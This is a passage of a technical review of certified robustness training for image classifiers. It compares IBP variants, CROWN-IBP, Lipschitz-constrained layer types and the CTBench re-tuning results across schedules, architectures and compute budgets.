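| Epochs | Method | CNN-7 | Wide-ResNet | ResNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | IBP | 69.88 ± 0.10 | 69.77 ± 0.32 | 71.19 ± 0.21 |
| 70 | CROWN-IBP | 71.29 ± 0.19 | 71.82 ± 0.30 | 72.50 ± 0.20 |
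| 70 | Improved IBP | 68.81 ± 0.24 | 68.71 ± 0.29 | 70.62 ± 0.59 |
| 160 | IBP | 67.01 ± 0.29 | 67.45 ± 0.21 | 68.28 ± 0.15 |
| 160 | CROWN-IBP | 69.67 ± 0.38 | 70.07 ± 0.42 | 71.26 ± 0.11 |
| 160 | Improved IBP | 65.58 ± 0.32 | 65.91 ± 0.14 | 66.91 ± 0.40 |

Improved IBP ranks first and CROWN-IBP last on all three networks and both schedules, and the order is the same for standard error. On CNN-7 at 160 epochs, the standard errors were 51.72% for improved IBP, 53.80% for IBP and 58.76% for CROWN-IBP. Improved IBP therefore didn't gain robustness by giving up standard accuracy. The evidence is weakest for ResNeXt at 70 epochs, where improved IBP leads IBP by 0.57 points and has a standard deviation of 0.59.

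The number of epochs matters more than the choice between the two versions of IBP. Training for 160 epochs instead of 70 lowers plain IBP's verified error on CNN-7 by 2.87 points, twice the improved method's lead of 1.43 points at 160 epochs. A table comparing plain IBP at 160 epochs with improved IBP at 70 would show plain IBP ahead by 1.80 points.

Shi and colleagues built their method for short schedules, but its lead was larger with 160 epochs than with 70 on every network. It grew from 1.07 to 1.43 points on CNN-7 and from 0.57 to 1.37 points on ResNeXt. This suggests that the remedies do more than speed up convergence, although both schedules are short by the standards of earlier work.

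The order of the two older methods can change at other radii. With the 160-epoch schedule on CNN-7, CROWN-IBP was slightly ahead of IBP at 2/255 (48.28% against 48.75%) but about 3 points behind at 16/255 (79.43% against 76.36%). Improved IBP had the lowest error at both radii (47.15% and 75.52%).

### Results on TinyImageNet

For TinyImageNet at 1/255, every run lasted 80 epochs, including 1 epoch of clean training. Shi and colleagues tried increasing the radius over 10 and 20 epochs, then trained at the full radius for the remaining epochs. The table gives verified error in per cent.

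| Network | Ramp-up epochs | IBP | CROWN-IBP | Improved IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 10 | 82.92 | 82.81 | 82.45 |
| CNN-7 | 20 | 82.84 | 83.35 | 82.36 |
| Wide-ResNet | 10 | 83.00 | 83.65 | 82.49 |
| Wide-ResNet | 20 | 83.17 | 83.08 | 82.75 |
| ResNeXt | 10 | 87.15 | 89.11 | 85.77 |
| ResNeXt | 20 | 87.10 | 86.43 | 85.78 |

Improved IBP again has the lowest error in every row. But on CNN-7 it beats the next-best method by less than half a point, and the paper lists no repeated runs for this dataset.

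IBP and CROWN-IBP each have the lower error in three rows. On ResNeXt, moving 10 epochs from the full radius to the ramp-up lowered CROWN-IBP's error by 2.68 points, which put it ahead of IBP. The total stayed at 80 epochs, so the number of epochs alone doesn't explain which method has the lower error.

### Batch normalisation as a confound

Shi and colleagues also added their remedies to plain IBP in different combinations. The table gives the mean verified error over five runs, in per cent, for CNN-7 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

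| Batch normalisation | Initialisation | Penalties | 70 epochs | 160 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Xavier | None | 70.18 | 69.43 |
| Convolutions only | Xavier | None | 71.12 | 69.21 |
| Every hidden layer | Xavier | None | 69.88 | 67.01 |
| Every hidden layer | New | None | 69.60 | 67.63 |
| Every hidden layer | New | Tightness | 68.96 | 66.74 |
| Every hidden layer | New | Balance | 69.38 | 66.46 |
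| Every hidden layer | Xavier | Both | 69.29 | 66.34 |
| Every hidden layer | New | Both | 68.81 | 65.58 |

At 160 epochs, full batch normalisation alone lowers plain IBP's verified error by 2.42 points, from 69.43% to 67.01%. The new initialisation and both penalties together lower it by another 1.43 points. If Shi and colleagues had given full normalisation only to their own method, its lead over IBP would have been 3.85 points, mostly because of the change in network.

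Nearly all of the gain from normalisation comes from the normalisation layer after the hidden fully connected layer. With normalisation after the convolutions only, the error is 69.21%. The CNN-7 in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* uses this arrangement. Two papers could both report using "CNN-7 with batch normalisation" and differ by 2.20 points even with the same training method. A claim that two methods used the same architecture therefore needs to specify where the normalisation layers are.

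Each remedy's effect depends on which others are already in place. On its own, the new initialisation slightly raises the error at 160 epochs, from 67.01% to 67.63%, but removing it from the complete method also raises the error, from 65.58% to 66.34%. Shi and colleagues explain that the penalties keep tightening the bounds during the ramp-up and that the new initialisation makes this easier. The effect also depends on the schedule. At 70 epochs, full normalisation lowers plain IBP's error by only 0.30 points.

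Normalisation also helps some methods more than others. In additional 160-epoch experiments, Shi and colleagues removed the centring and scaling from the normalisation layers of their complete method and added normalisation to CROWN-IBP. The verified errors below, in per cent, include these results and those above.

| Method | Without full normalisation | With full normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.43 | 67.01 |
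| Improved IBP | 69.91 | 65.58 |
| CROWN-IBP without loss fusion | 68.02 | 66.93 |
| CROWN-IBP with loss fusion | 76.11 | 68.8 |

Without full normalisation, CROWN-IBP without loss fusion has the lowest error, and improved IBP does no better than plain IBP. The new initialisation and penalties seem to work only on a normalised network. In the run without centring or scaling, 90.57% of neurons were inactive and 7.37% active, compared with 75.90% and 21.30% with full normalisation. Using one network for every method prevents differences between networks from confounding the comparison, but the resulting ranking of methods may hold only for networks of that kind.

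Loss fusion appears to account for most of CROWN-IBP's deficit in the main CIFAR-10 results. CROWN-IBP with loss fusion was 2.66 points behind plain IBP on CNN-7 at 160 epochs, but the table shows the two practically level when loss fusion is removed. The table's CROWN-IBP figures are probably from single runs, though, since it gives 68.8% with loss fusion, while the five-run mean was 69.67%.

Different programs can run networks with identical layers in different ways. Mao and colleagues found two problems with batch normalisation in earlier implementations. When a batch didn't fit in memory, some programs processed it in pieces and normalised each piece with its own statistics, which are less reliable because they come from fewer images. Some programs also used long-run averages for the attack but the current batch's statistics for the ordinary loss, so the two losses effectively came from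 different networks. Mao and colleagues point out that readers could find these problems only by reading the code.

### The case for one common schedule

Giving every method the same schedule ensures that gains from longer training aren't credited to the method. The 70-epoch and 160-epoch results show how large those gains can be. A shared schedule also stops researchers from tuning the schedule for their own method while leaving the others on an old one. For someone who can train for only 160 epochs, the method that does best at 160 epochs is the right choice, even if another would do better at 2,000.

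Equal epochs don't mean equal computation, but in this experiment the difference between the two versions of IBP is small. The penalties make improved IBP about 9% slower, and plain IBP could use that time to train for about 14 more epochs. Between 70 and 160 epochs, plain IBP's error fell by about 0.03 points per epoch. At that rate, 14 more epochs would lower its error by less than half a point, so the extra computation can't explain improved IBP's lead of 1.43 points.

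### The case against it

Some methods may need longer training schedules than others. Shi and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote to their results that CROWN-IBP with loss fusion does badly on short schedules and usually needs a longer one. A comparison at 70 and 160 epochs therefore favours a method designed for short training.

Xu and colleagues had run a controlled comparison at 2,000 epochs, also at 8/255, and got the opposite order. On their CNN-7, verified error was 69.56% for plain IBP and 66.62% for CROWN-IBP with loss fusion. CROWN-IBP was also ahead on three other networks, by 2.02 to 2.27 points. Within each paper, the two methods used the same networks and schedule, so neither comparison has the problems of a table that quotes results from other papers.

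The papers also differ in batch normalisation, batch size and training radius, but comparing each method's results across the two papers suggests that the number of epochs explains much of the difference. Plain IBP on CNN-7 with normalised convolutions had an error of 69.21% after 160 epochs in one paper and 69.56% after 2,000 in the other, so the longer schedule had no visible benefit. The error of CROWN-IBP with loss fusion fell from 69.67% to 66.62% with the longer schedule, even though the network in that run lacked the useful normalisation layer.

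Training for moderately longer doesn't seem to be enough to close the gap between CROWN-IBP and IBP. In CTBench, Mao and colleagues tuned each method and trained for 240 epochs at 8/255. CROWN-IBP with loss fusion had a verified error of 67.41%, compared with 64.72% for IBP with Shi and colleagues' improvements. This gap of 2.69 points is smaller than the 4.09 points at 160 epochs, but still wide. On TinyImageNet, with 160 epochs, CROWN-IBP's verified error was 2.32 points lower than IBP's.

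The need for long training seems to come from loss fusion rather than CROWN-IBP itself. Zhang and colleagues, who didn't use loss fusion, trained 17 smaller networks on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs each, with ramp-ups of 30, 60, 90 and 120 epochs. CROWN-IBP did better than IBP at every ramp-up length. Without the ordinary loss to stabilize training, IBP failed to converge reliably on some networks when the ramp-up was short.

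Shortening a schedule in proportion can also hurt a method whose settings suit a longer one. A network built from ℓ∞-distance neurons had a published verified error of 64.90% after 800 epochs. When Shi and colleagues shortened its schedule to 160 epochs, its verified error was 68.44%. On the short schedule the network was clearly worse than improved IBP, which had a mean error of 65.58%, but with its original schedule it was slightly better than that mean.

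The short schedules show that 160 epochs are enough for improved IBP to reach 65.58%, and that plain IBP and CROWN-IBP with loss fusion do worse under the same conditions. They are weaker evidence that improved IBP is the better method in general.

Shi and colleagues' 160-epoch schedule has become a standard one. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* takes its schedules from CTBench, and its CIFAR-10 schedule at 2/255 has the same phases and learning-rate cuts as the Shi schedule. A new method that needs a different schedule could look worse than it is if it is trained on this one.

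Kaulen and colleagues fix the total number of epochs but tune the lengths of clean training and ramp-up separately for each method. The best lengths differed between methods. IBP did better with longer clean training and ramp-up than in earlier work. SABR benefited from a longer ramp-up on CIFAR-10 and a shorter one on TinyImageNet, while MTL-IBP at 2/255 needed more clean epochs. This tuning prevents a poorly divided schedule from putting a method at a disadvantage, but it doesn't help a method that needs more epochs in total.

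### Several lengths instead of one

Training each method at several lengths gives a curve of verified error against training compute. If one method's curve is lower everywhere, that method is better at any amount of compute in the range tested. If the curves cross, the better method changes at the crossing point. A single schedule gives only one point per method, which can't distinguish a method that learns quickly from one that ends up with a better network.

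The runs have to cover a wide range of training lengths. On CNN-7, increasing training from 70 to 160 epochs reduced error by 1.62 points for CROWN-IBP with loss fusion, 2.87 for IBP and 3.23 for improved IBP. Xu and colleagues' result at 2,000 epochs suggests that CROWN-IBP keeps improving long after plain IBP has stopped, whereas extrapolating from the shorter runs would predict that it falls further behind. Ideally, each method would be trained for increasing lengths until further training no longer helps.

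Every point on the curve needs its own training run, because the network halfway through a 160-epoch run doesn't show what an 80-epoch schedule would have produced. At that stage, the radius has only just reached its target and the learning rate hasn't yet dropped. Runs of 80, 160, 320 and 640 epochs add up to 1,200 epochs. At the speed Shi and colleagues measured for plain IBP on CNN-7, that would take about 18 hours on one RTX 2080 Ti, or about 91 hours with five runs at each length.

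An option that takes less compute is to train every method twice, once on the common short schedule and once on the longest schedule that any of their designers recommend. For Shi and colleagues' comparison, this would have required training improved IBP and CROWN-IBP for 2,000 epochs on the fully normalised CNN-7. Without those runs, it is unclear whether CROWN-IBP with loss fusion would eventually have overtaken improved IBP.

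## Comparisons across different architectures

Using the same network for every method keeps readers from mistaking a better network for a better training method. Changing the depth, width or layer type can alter verified error, time per epoch and ease of verification at once. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, switching improved IBP from CNN-7 to ResNeXt raised verified error by 1.33 points, nearly as much as improved IBP's lead over plain IBP on CNN-7. But some methods are themselves network designs, and requiring CNN-7 would exclude them.

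### Width and depth under IBP

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) tests IBP training on versions of CNN-7 between half and 16 times the usual width. Certified accuracy on the training images rose with each increase in width, though by less each time, while the interval bounds slowly loosened. The paper recommends adding capacity through width instead of depth, because extra layers loosen the bounds more.

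Under Xavier initialisation, interval widths grow by a factor of √n/4 per layer, where n is the number of inputs per neuron. This gives a rough idea of how much the architecture matters. Doubling the number of filters in CNN-7 doubles n in five hidden layers, which makes the final intervals about 5.7 times as wide. Adding two more convolutions with 128 input channels makes them 72 times as wide. The newer initialisation removes this growth at the start of training, and Shi and colleagues found that it helps deep networks most.

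### Five networks on CIFAR-10 at 2/255

Kaulen and colleagues tested whether the advantage of width holds across the whole trade-off between standard and certified accuracy. They tuned four training methods on each of five networks: CNN-7, a narrow version with half the filters, a wide version with twice as many, the shallower CNN-5 and the deeper CNN-9. For two of the methods, the table gives the GPU time for the hyperparameter search and the average time to verify an image.

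| Network | IBP search (hours) | MTL-IBP search (hours) | IBP verification (seconds) | MTL-IBP verification (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-5 | 63 | 114 | 2.2 | 9.3 |
| Narrow CNN-7 | 75 | 182 | 2.5 | 16.6 |
| CNN-7 | 96 | 237 | 7.4 | 47.4 |
| CNN-9 | 141 | 340 | 4.0 | 13.6 |
| Wide CNN-7 | 164 | 409 | 4.7 | 14.0 |

Verification of the standard CNN-7 had a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The other four networks had a limit of 300 seconds, so their times are comparable only with one another. Even among those four, a larger network didn't always take longer. With MTL-IBP, the wide CNN-7 took less time per image than the narrow one. Each network had its own tuned settings, which also affect how hard it is to verify.

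Wide CNN-7 gave very strong results across the trade-off, but the Pareto fronts also included other architectures. The MTL-IBP and CROWN-IBP fronts each included one CNN-5 network. Standard CNN-7 networks made up over half of the SABR front, mostly at the end with higher certified accuracy. The MTL-IBP front included three standard CNN-7 networks, and the IBP front included only one.

The best network therefore depends partly on the training method. The standard CNN-7 suits SABR well, but IBP could usually do better with a wider network. This weakens the case for comparing methods on a single fixed network, although doing so is still the simplest way to isolate the effect of a loss function.

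The 300-second limit may have favoured smaller networks, because a verifier processes fewer subproblems per second on a large one. Kaulen and colleagues, who call the experiment preliminary, had to halve the number of subproblems processed at once for wide CNN-7 and CNN-9. It is also unclear whether they used the 300-second limit for standard CNN-7 in this comparison. If they reused its 1,000-second results, the verifier had over three times as long per image on that network as on the others, which could explain part of its strong results with SABR.

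### ℓ∞-distance networks

An ordinary neuron multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. A neuron in an ℓ∞-distance network compares each input with a weight and outputs the largest difference, plus a bias:

u(x) = max over i of |xᵢ − wᵢ| + b

If each input changes by at most ε, each of these differences also changes by at most ε, and so does the output. The same argument applies to every later layer, so each class score changes by at most ε. The classification is proven robust if the correct class leads by more than 2ε. At ε = 8/255, a lead of more than 16/255 is enough, and computing the lead takes one ordinary pass through the network.

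This property comes from the neurons themselves, so no loss function could give it to CNN-7. A comparison of ℓ∞-distance networks with IBP therefore has to allow different architectures.

Shi and colleagues compared improved IBP with an ℓ∞-distance network. The network had a verified error of 64.90% after 800 epochs, and 68.44% when they scaled its schedule down proportionally to 160 epochs. With the 800-epoch schedule, its standard error was 48.32%, lower than the 51.06% of their best improved IBP run.

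A proportional cut may not be neutral for this network because its training schedule is unusual. A neuron's output depends only on the input furthest from its weight, so only one weight per neuron receives a gradient at each step. To get around this, training starts with an ℓp distance, to which every input contributes, and gradually raises p to infinity while the perturbation radius also grows. Dividing the schedule by five makes both p and the radius increase five times as fast.

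When Shi and colleagues shortened their own schedule from 160 epochs to 70, they cut the ramp-up by three-quarters but training at the full radius by only about 40%. Even with this more careful cut, improved IBP's verified error rose by 3.23 points. The ℓ∞-distance network lost 3.54 points after a much larger reduction in training, so it doesn't seem unusually sensitive to short schedules.

The 68.44% is a fair measure of how the published recipe performs when its schedule is compressed to a fifth of its length, but it does not establish the best result the architecture can reach in 160 epochs. Finding that would require tuning the growth of p and the radius for the shorter schedule. Even with equal epochs, the relative GPU time is unknown, because these layers take the largest of many differences instead of summing products, and the CIFAR-10 timings from Shi and colleagues don't cover them.

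Both results are for the 2021 version of the network. Later designs in the same family, such as SortNet, need to be compared separately with current IBP-based methods.

### Networks with a known Lipschitz constant

The ℓ∞-distance network is one example of a Lipschitz-constrained network, whose design limits how fast its output can change. A function F has Lipschitz constant L if, for any two inputs x and x′,

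‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

Most of these networks measure distance in the ℓ2 norm. If the input moves by a distance r, the vector of class scores moves by at most L·r. The gap between two scores can then shrink by at most √2·L·r, since one score may fall while the other rises. The prediction is therefore safe within the radius

certified radius = (highest score − second-highest score) ÷ (√2 · L)

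With L = 1, a lead of 0.3 gives a certified radius of about 0.21. The usual test radius for these networks is 36/255, or about 0.14, which needs a lead of 0.2.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that this certificate requires a single forward pass and no external verifier. The pass also gives a radius for each image, so researchers can report certified accuracy at several test radii without extra work.

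A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, so most designs keep each layer's constant at or below 1. For a linear layer, the constant is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector. An orthogonal matrix is ideal because it preserves every vector's length, so the layer stays within the limit without shrinking the differences between classes. Much of the research is on keeping the weights of convolutions orthogonal, or nearly so, without too much computation.

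Researchers who proposed Lipschitz layers have found it hard to compare them on equal terms. *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021), which introduces the CPL layer, states that CPL differs too much from two rival layer types for all three to share an architecture. It instead compares CPL with retrained networks that use SOC layers, the best published design for Cayley layers, and figures copied from a paper whose code was not yet public.

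### Seven layer types with the same training time

Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024) showed in *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* that different types of layer can be compared on a shared architecture. They built one convolutional network that could use any of seven types of layer, and kept the activation function, loss and optimiser the same. Because epoch times differ greatly between these layers, they fixed the training time at 2, 10 or 24 hours on one A100 GPU.

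They timed an epoch for each layer type and network size, then set the number of epochs to fill the budget. The four sizes were XS (1 to 2 million parameters), S (4 to 8 million), M (16 to 32 million) and L (64 to 128 million). For each layer type and size, they tried 16 random choices of learning rate and weight decay, using two-hour runs scored on held-out training images. The table gives certified accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 after 24 hours. The last column, from the paper's technical appendix, shows how many epochs fitted into two hours at size M.

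| Layer type | XS | S | M | L | Epochs in 2 hours (M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 59.1 | 60.8 | 61.0 | 61.5 | 367 |
| BCOP | 58.5 | 59.3 | 60.5 | 61.5 | 94 |
| Cayley | 59.5 | 61.1 | 61.0 | 60.1 | 70 |
| CPL | 62.5 | 64.2 | 65.1 | 65.2 | 522 |
| LOT | 63.4 | 64.6 | 58.7 | Out of memory | 11 |
| SLL | 61.0 | 62.0 | 62.8 | 62.3 | 353 |
| SOC | 61.3 | 62.9 | 66.3 | 65.4 | 201 |

LOT has the highest certified accuracy at the two smaller sizes and the lowest at size M, where SOC leads it by 7.6 points. The number of epochs probably explains much of this change in rank. LOT makes its weights orthogonal through repeated matrix multiplications, and the computation they require grows with the cube of the number of channels and with the size of the image. At size M, LOT completed 11 epochs in the time SOC completed 201. With 201 epochs, LOT might have done much better, but it would have used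 about 18 times as much GPU time.

However, slow layers sometimes gave the best results. SOC, which applies five convolutions per layer during training, was best on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. LOT was best on TinyImageNet, at size S. Size M usually did better than size L, because the largest networks completed too few epochs to benefit from their capacity. Considering memory and speed as well as accuracy, Prach and colleagues favour CPL, but they suggest SOC for people with plenty of computing time.

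Testing every method on the same network can still favor some of them. The network Prach and colleagues used had no skip connections, which carry a layer's input around the layer and add it to the output. CPL, SLL and SOC have an equivalent path inside the layer itself, and the study found that these three generally did better. Adding skip connections to the network might have helped the other four.

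Prach and colleagues left the Sandwich layer out of their main comparison because, in the shared network, its gradients shrank from about 0.18 at the output to less than a millionth near the input. Sandwich does well in a network of its own, however. In published TinyImageNet results, a Sandwich network with 39 million parameters reached 24.7% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255, compared with 23.2% for an SLL network with 1.1 billion parameters.

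Testing the layers in the same network showed that the public code for one of them, ECO, produced layers that exceeded the Lipschitz limit in that network. This would have made the certificates invalid.

The rankings are limited because the 24-hour runs reused learning rates found in two-hour runs, and those rates may not suit longer training equally well for every layer. Brau and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the 2024 comparison, decline to rank the layers, saying that the best choice depends on memory, compute, architecture and the target radius.

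### Scaling to billions of parameters

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) changes both the optimiser and the layers. Most earlier methods rebuild an orthogonal matrix from unconstrained parameters at every step. LipNeXt stores the matrix itself, updates it by multiplying it by a nearly orthogonal matrix, and corrects the accumulated error once per epoch.

LipNeXt also has no convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves distances only if it shifts the image, possibly with a change of sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one pixel to mix information between neighbouring positions, and uses orthogonal matrices for the rest of the computation. Like ℓ∞-distance neurons, it cannot be tested on CNN-7.

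On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt with 64 million parameters has a certified accuracy of 71.2% at 36/255, compared with 70.6% for BRONet, an earlier convolutional design with 68 million. At 108/255, the gap widens to 3.4 points (45.9% against 42.5%). AOL with 136 million parameters reaches 49.0% at this larger radius, but its standard accuracy is about 10 points lower.

Enlarging LipNeXt to 256 million parameters raises certified accuracy to 73.2% at radius 36/255 but lowers it to 43.3% at 108/255, so which network is better depends on the radius. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting on a small dataset.

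The full ImageNet dataset, with 1,000 classes and much larger images, leaves more room for growth. The table gives certified accuracy at 36/255 for LipNeXt and the earlier designs BRONet and LiResNet. The times are for one machine with eight H100 GPUs.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images in training | Minutes per epoch | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 5.3 | 35.0 |
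| BRONet | 86 million | No | 10.5 | 37.6 |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | Not given | 40.7 |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 8.9 | 40.3 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 17.8 | 41.2 |

A training epoch takes less time for LipNeXt with one billion parameters than for BRONet with 86 million. BRONet uses high-precision complex numbers, whereas LipNeXt uses only matrix multiplications and shifts, which run well in a fast 16-bit format. Matching parameter counts would have left LipNeXt with far less GPU time than BRONet. Brau and colleagues caution that the low precision makes LipNeXt's guarantee depend on rounding throughout training as well as in the final certificate.

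The number of parameters doesn't determine certified accuracy either. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, Hu and colleagues trained five LipNeXt networks with about a billion parameters each, ranging from 8 very wide layers to 128 narrow ones. Certified accuracy at a radius of 1 was 28.6% with 8 layers, 30.0% with 32 and 28.9% with 128. With the width fixed at 2,048, going from 8 layers to 32 added 3.8 points, but going from 32 to 128 added only 0.6. Widening a 32-layer network from 1,024 to 4,096 added 7.1 points, with no sign of levelling off.

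### Generated training data

The two BRONet rows show that extra data can matter as much as a new architecture. Adding images generated by a diffusion model to the training data raised BRONet's certified accuracy on ImageNet by 3.1 points. That puts it 0.4 points ahead of LipNeXt, which used no generated images but has a billion parameters, nearly 12 times as many as BRONet.

The effect is larger on CIFAR-10. The table shows the certified accuracy (%) of two designs, each with the same number of parameters in both conditions.

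| Design | Radius | Original images only | With generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRO layers, 68 million parameters | 36/255 | 70.6 | 78.3 |
| BRO layers, 68 million parameters | 108/255 | 42.5 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | 36/255 | 73.2 | 79.2 |
| LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | 108/255 | 43.3 | 54.9 |

BRO layers gain more from generated images than LipNeXt does at both radii. The images reduce LipNeXt's lead at 36/255 from 2.6 points to 0.9, even though LipNeXt has nearly four times as many parameters. A table that listed LipNeXt without generated images and BRO with them would show BRO 5.1 points ahead.

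Generated data also narrows the differences between layer types. Hu and colleagues quote results for seven earlier designs with 59 to 83 million parameters, all trained with generated images. Their certified accuracies at 36/255 range from 76.4% to 78.3%. LOT, which led among small networks in the 24-hour comparison, comes last, 1.3 points behind Cayley, one of the weaker layers in that comparison. The networks, training time and data all differ between the two comparisons, so it isn't clear which of these changed the order.

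According to Brau and colleagues, certified accuracy keeps rising as researchers add generated images, but with diminishing returns. They cite *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024), by Prach and Lampert, for the finding that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about five points of certified accuracy. That is more than the gap between most pairs of layers in the tables above. Comparisons between architectures therefore need to use the same training data, or at least report results with and without the additional images.

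Extra data also makes epochs harder to interpret. If the training set grows from 50,000 images to a million, one epoch contains 20 times as many weight updates at the same batch size, so comparing two runs by epochs alone could give one method 20 times as much training. Training the image generator and producing the images also take time, which researchers can treat like the time spent training a teacher network that several users may share.

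### What to match when the networks differ

Matching the number of parameters makes sense when memory is the main constraint on the finished network. It favours designs that do a lot of computation with each parameter, because the comparison ignores that computation. BRONet benefits on ImageNet, as does LOT among the larger networks on CIFAR-10. Fast designs with many parameters, such as LipNeXt, do worse than they would under a time limit. Researchers also have to choose a depth and width within the parameter limit, and this choice changed LipNeXt's result by 1.4 points.

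Equal GPU time is closer to what a user pays for, but it penalises methods with slow code. BRONet would do better under this rule if software libraries supported complex numbers at lower precision, even with no change to the method. A short time limit also favours small networks. In the comparison by Prach and colleagues, the largest networks had usually not overtaken those of size M at 24 hours, but a longer limit might change that.

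A limit on training time doesn't count verification, which can take most of the total time. Kaulen and colleagues trained a CNN-7 with MTL-IBP for a perturbation radius of 2/255, and verifying it took an average of 47 seconds per image, or about 132 GPU-hours for the whole test set. A Lipschitz-constrained network needs only one forward pass per image. Counting both training and verification therefore favours Lipschitz designs and networks that suit fast verifiers. Even when the total compute is matched, a certified accuracy for ℓ2 can't be ranked against one for ℓ∞.

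Plotting verified error against training compute for several network sizes avoids choosing a single compute budget. Readers can compare methods at the scale relevant to them, whether they have a small GPU or work in a large laboratory. Every method needs the same hyperparameter search budget at each point on the curve, because otherwise the comparison favours groups that can do more tuning.

Comparisons across architectures also take a lot of computing time. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Prach and colleagues, 27 combinations of layer and size fitted in memory. Each needed 32 hours of search runs and 36 hours for the three training budgets, for a total of about 1,800 A100-hours on one dataset. Comparing seven layer types at only two sizes, with training budgets of 2 and 24 hours, would take about 800 A100-hours.

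## Benchmarks that re-tune every method

Comparing methods on the same network for the same number of epochs still leaves many choices open, including the learning rate, regularisation and loss weights. Researchers usually spend more effort tuning these for their own method than for the older ones they compare it with. Two benchmarks presented at the machine learning conference ICML address this by tuning every method afresh. They are CTBench (Mao et al., 2025) and a study by Kaulen et al. (2026). CTBench reports one network per method and setting, chosen mainly for its certified accuracy. The 2026 study reports a range of networks for each method, from those that favour standard accuracy (100% minus standard error) to those that favour certified accuracy.

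### How CTBench works

Mao and colleagues put IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR, TAPS, STAPS and MTL-IBP into one codebase. They train CNN-7 with every method, using the initialisation and ramp-up penalties of Shi and colleagues, the Adam optimiser and batches of 128 images. The schedule depends only on the dataset and radius. Training lasts 160 epochs for TinyImageNet and for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, including an 80-epoch ramp-up, and 240 epochs for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, including a 120-epoch ramp-up. They then run the same sequence of verifiers on each network, ending with MN-BaB.

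The training loss has the same form throughout:

loss = (1 − w) × ordinary loss + w × robust loss + penalties

The methods differ in their robust loss. In some earlier code, w had to be 1 because the ordinary and robust losses used different batch normalisation statistics. Mao and colleagues compute one set of statistics from the unmodified images in the whole batch and use it for the attack, the bounds and the ordinary loss. This let them tune w, and they found that values below 1 could greatly improve both standard and certified accuracy at small radii.

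They also noticed that networks trained with published settings often overfitted, so they tuned L1 regularisation, a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, until results on the training and validation images roughly matched.

Mao and colleagues searched a grid, a fixed list of values for each setting, but less thoroughly for some methods than for others. For SABR, they mostly kept the published ratio between the small box and the full ball, and otherwise only increased it. This choice mattered a great deal on TinyImageNet.

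### Published and re-tuned results

The table gives certified accuracy in per cent. The published figures are those that Mao and colleagues took from earlier papers.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255: published | CTBench | CIFAR-10, 8/255: published | CTBench | TinyImageNet, 1/255: published | CTBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 52.85 | 55.99 | 34.97 | 35.28 | 17.87 | 19.82 |
| CROWN-IBP | 53.97 | 57.11 | 33.38 | 32.59 | 17.93 | 22.14 |
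| SABR | 62.84 | 63.61 | 35.13 | 35.34 | 20.46 | 20.96 |
| TAPS | 61.56 | 61.27 | 35.10 | 35.25 | 20.82 | 21.58 |
| STAPS | 62.98 | 64.21 | 34.65 | 35.11 | 22.16 | 22.31 |
| MTL-IBP | 63.24 | 64.41 | 35.44 | 35.41 | 26.09 | 27.73 |

Mao and colleagues conclude that the advantage of recent methods drops significantly once older methods get the same treatment. This is true at 8/255, where MTL-IBP's lead over IBP falls from 0.47 points to 0.13, or 13 images in 10,000. At the smaller radii, MTL-IBP keeps most of its lead. The lead falls from 10.39 points to 8.42 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and from 8.22 to 7.91 on TinyImageNet.

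The methods nearly tie at 8/255, but they certify partly different sets of images. All six networks certified 2,268 of the test images, some but not all certified another 2,526, and none certified the remaining 5,206. Together, the networks certified 47.94% of the images, but no single network certified more than 35.41%.

Re-tuning also changed some rankings. On TinyImageNet, SABR was 2.53 points ahead of CROWN-IBP in the published results, but CROWN-IBP is 1.18 points ahead in CTBench.

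In three of the 18 comparisons, the re-tuned network had lower certified accuracy than the published one. MTL-IBP lost 0.03 points at 8/255, and TAPS lost 0.29 points at 2/255. Differences this small are unsurprising, since Mao and colleagues used one fixed seed and say that earlier papers reported the best of three. CROWN-IBP lost 0.79 points at 8/255. The training schedule is a likelier cause of that loss, because the published network had trained for 2,000 epochs and CROWN-IBP with loss fusion needs long training.

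In another seven comparisons, certified accuracy rose but standard accuracy fell. MTL-IBP on TinyImageNet gained 1.64 points of certified accuracy and lost 1.59 of standard accuracy. For someone who cares about both, the re-tuned network isn't clearly better.

### How much of the gain came from tuning

Part of the improvement came from the verifier. Shi and colleagues verified their IBP network for 2/255 with plain interval bounds and certified 52.85% of the images. The same bounds certify 54.22% for the CTBench network, and MN-BaB raises this to 55.99%. Of the 3.14 points gained, 1.37 came from training and 1.77 from better verification.

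Re-tuning seems not to have helped IBP at 8/255. Müller and colleagues certified 35.30% of the images by running MN-BaB on the published network, and the figure for the re-tuned network is 35.28%.

The table shows a gain of 3.14 points for CROWN-IBP at 2/255, but the older published network was better. Müller and colleagues certified 58.19% on it with MN-BaB, 1.08 points more than Mao and colleagues certified on theirs, and its standard accuracy was about 3.7 points higher. The published network had trained for 3,200 epochs without loss fusion, so CTBench's common schedule and its choice of the loss-fusion variant probably lowered CROWN-IBP's results.

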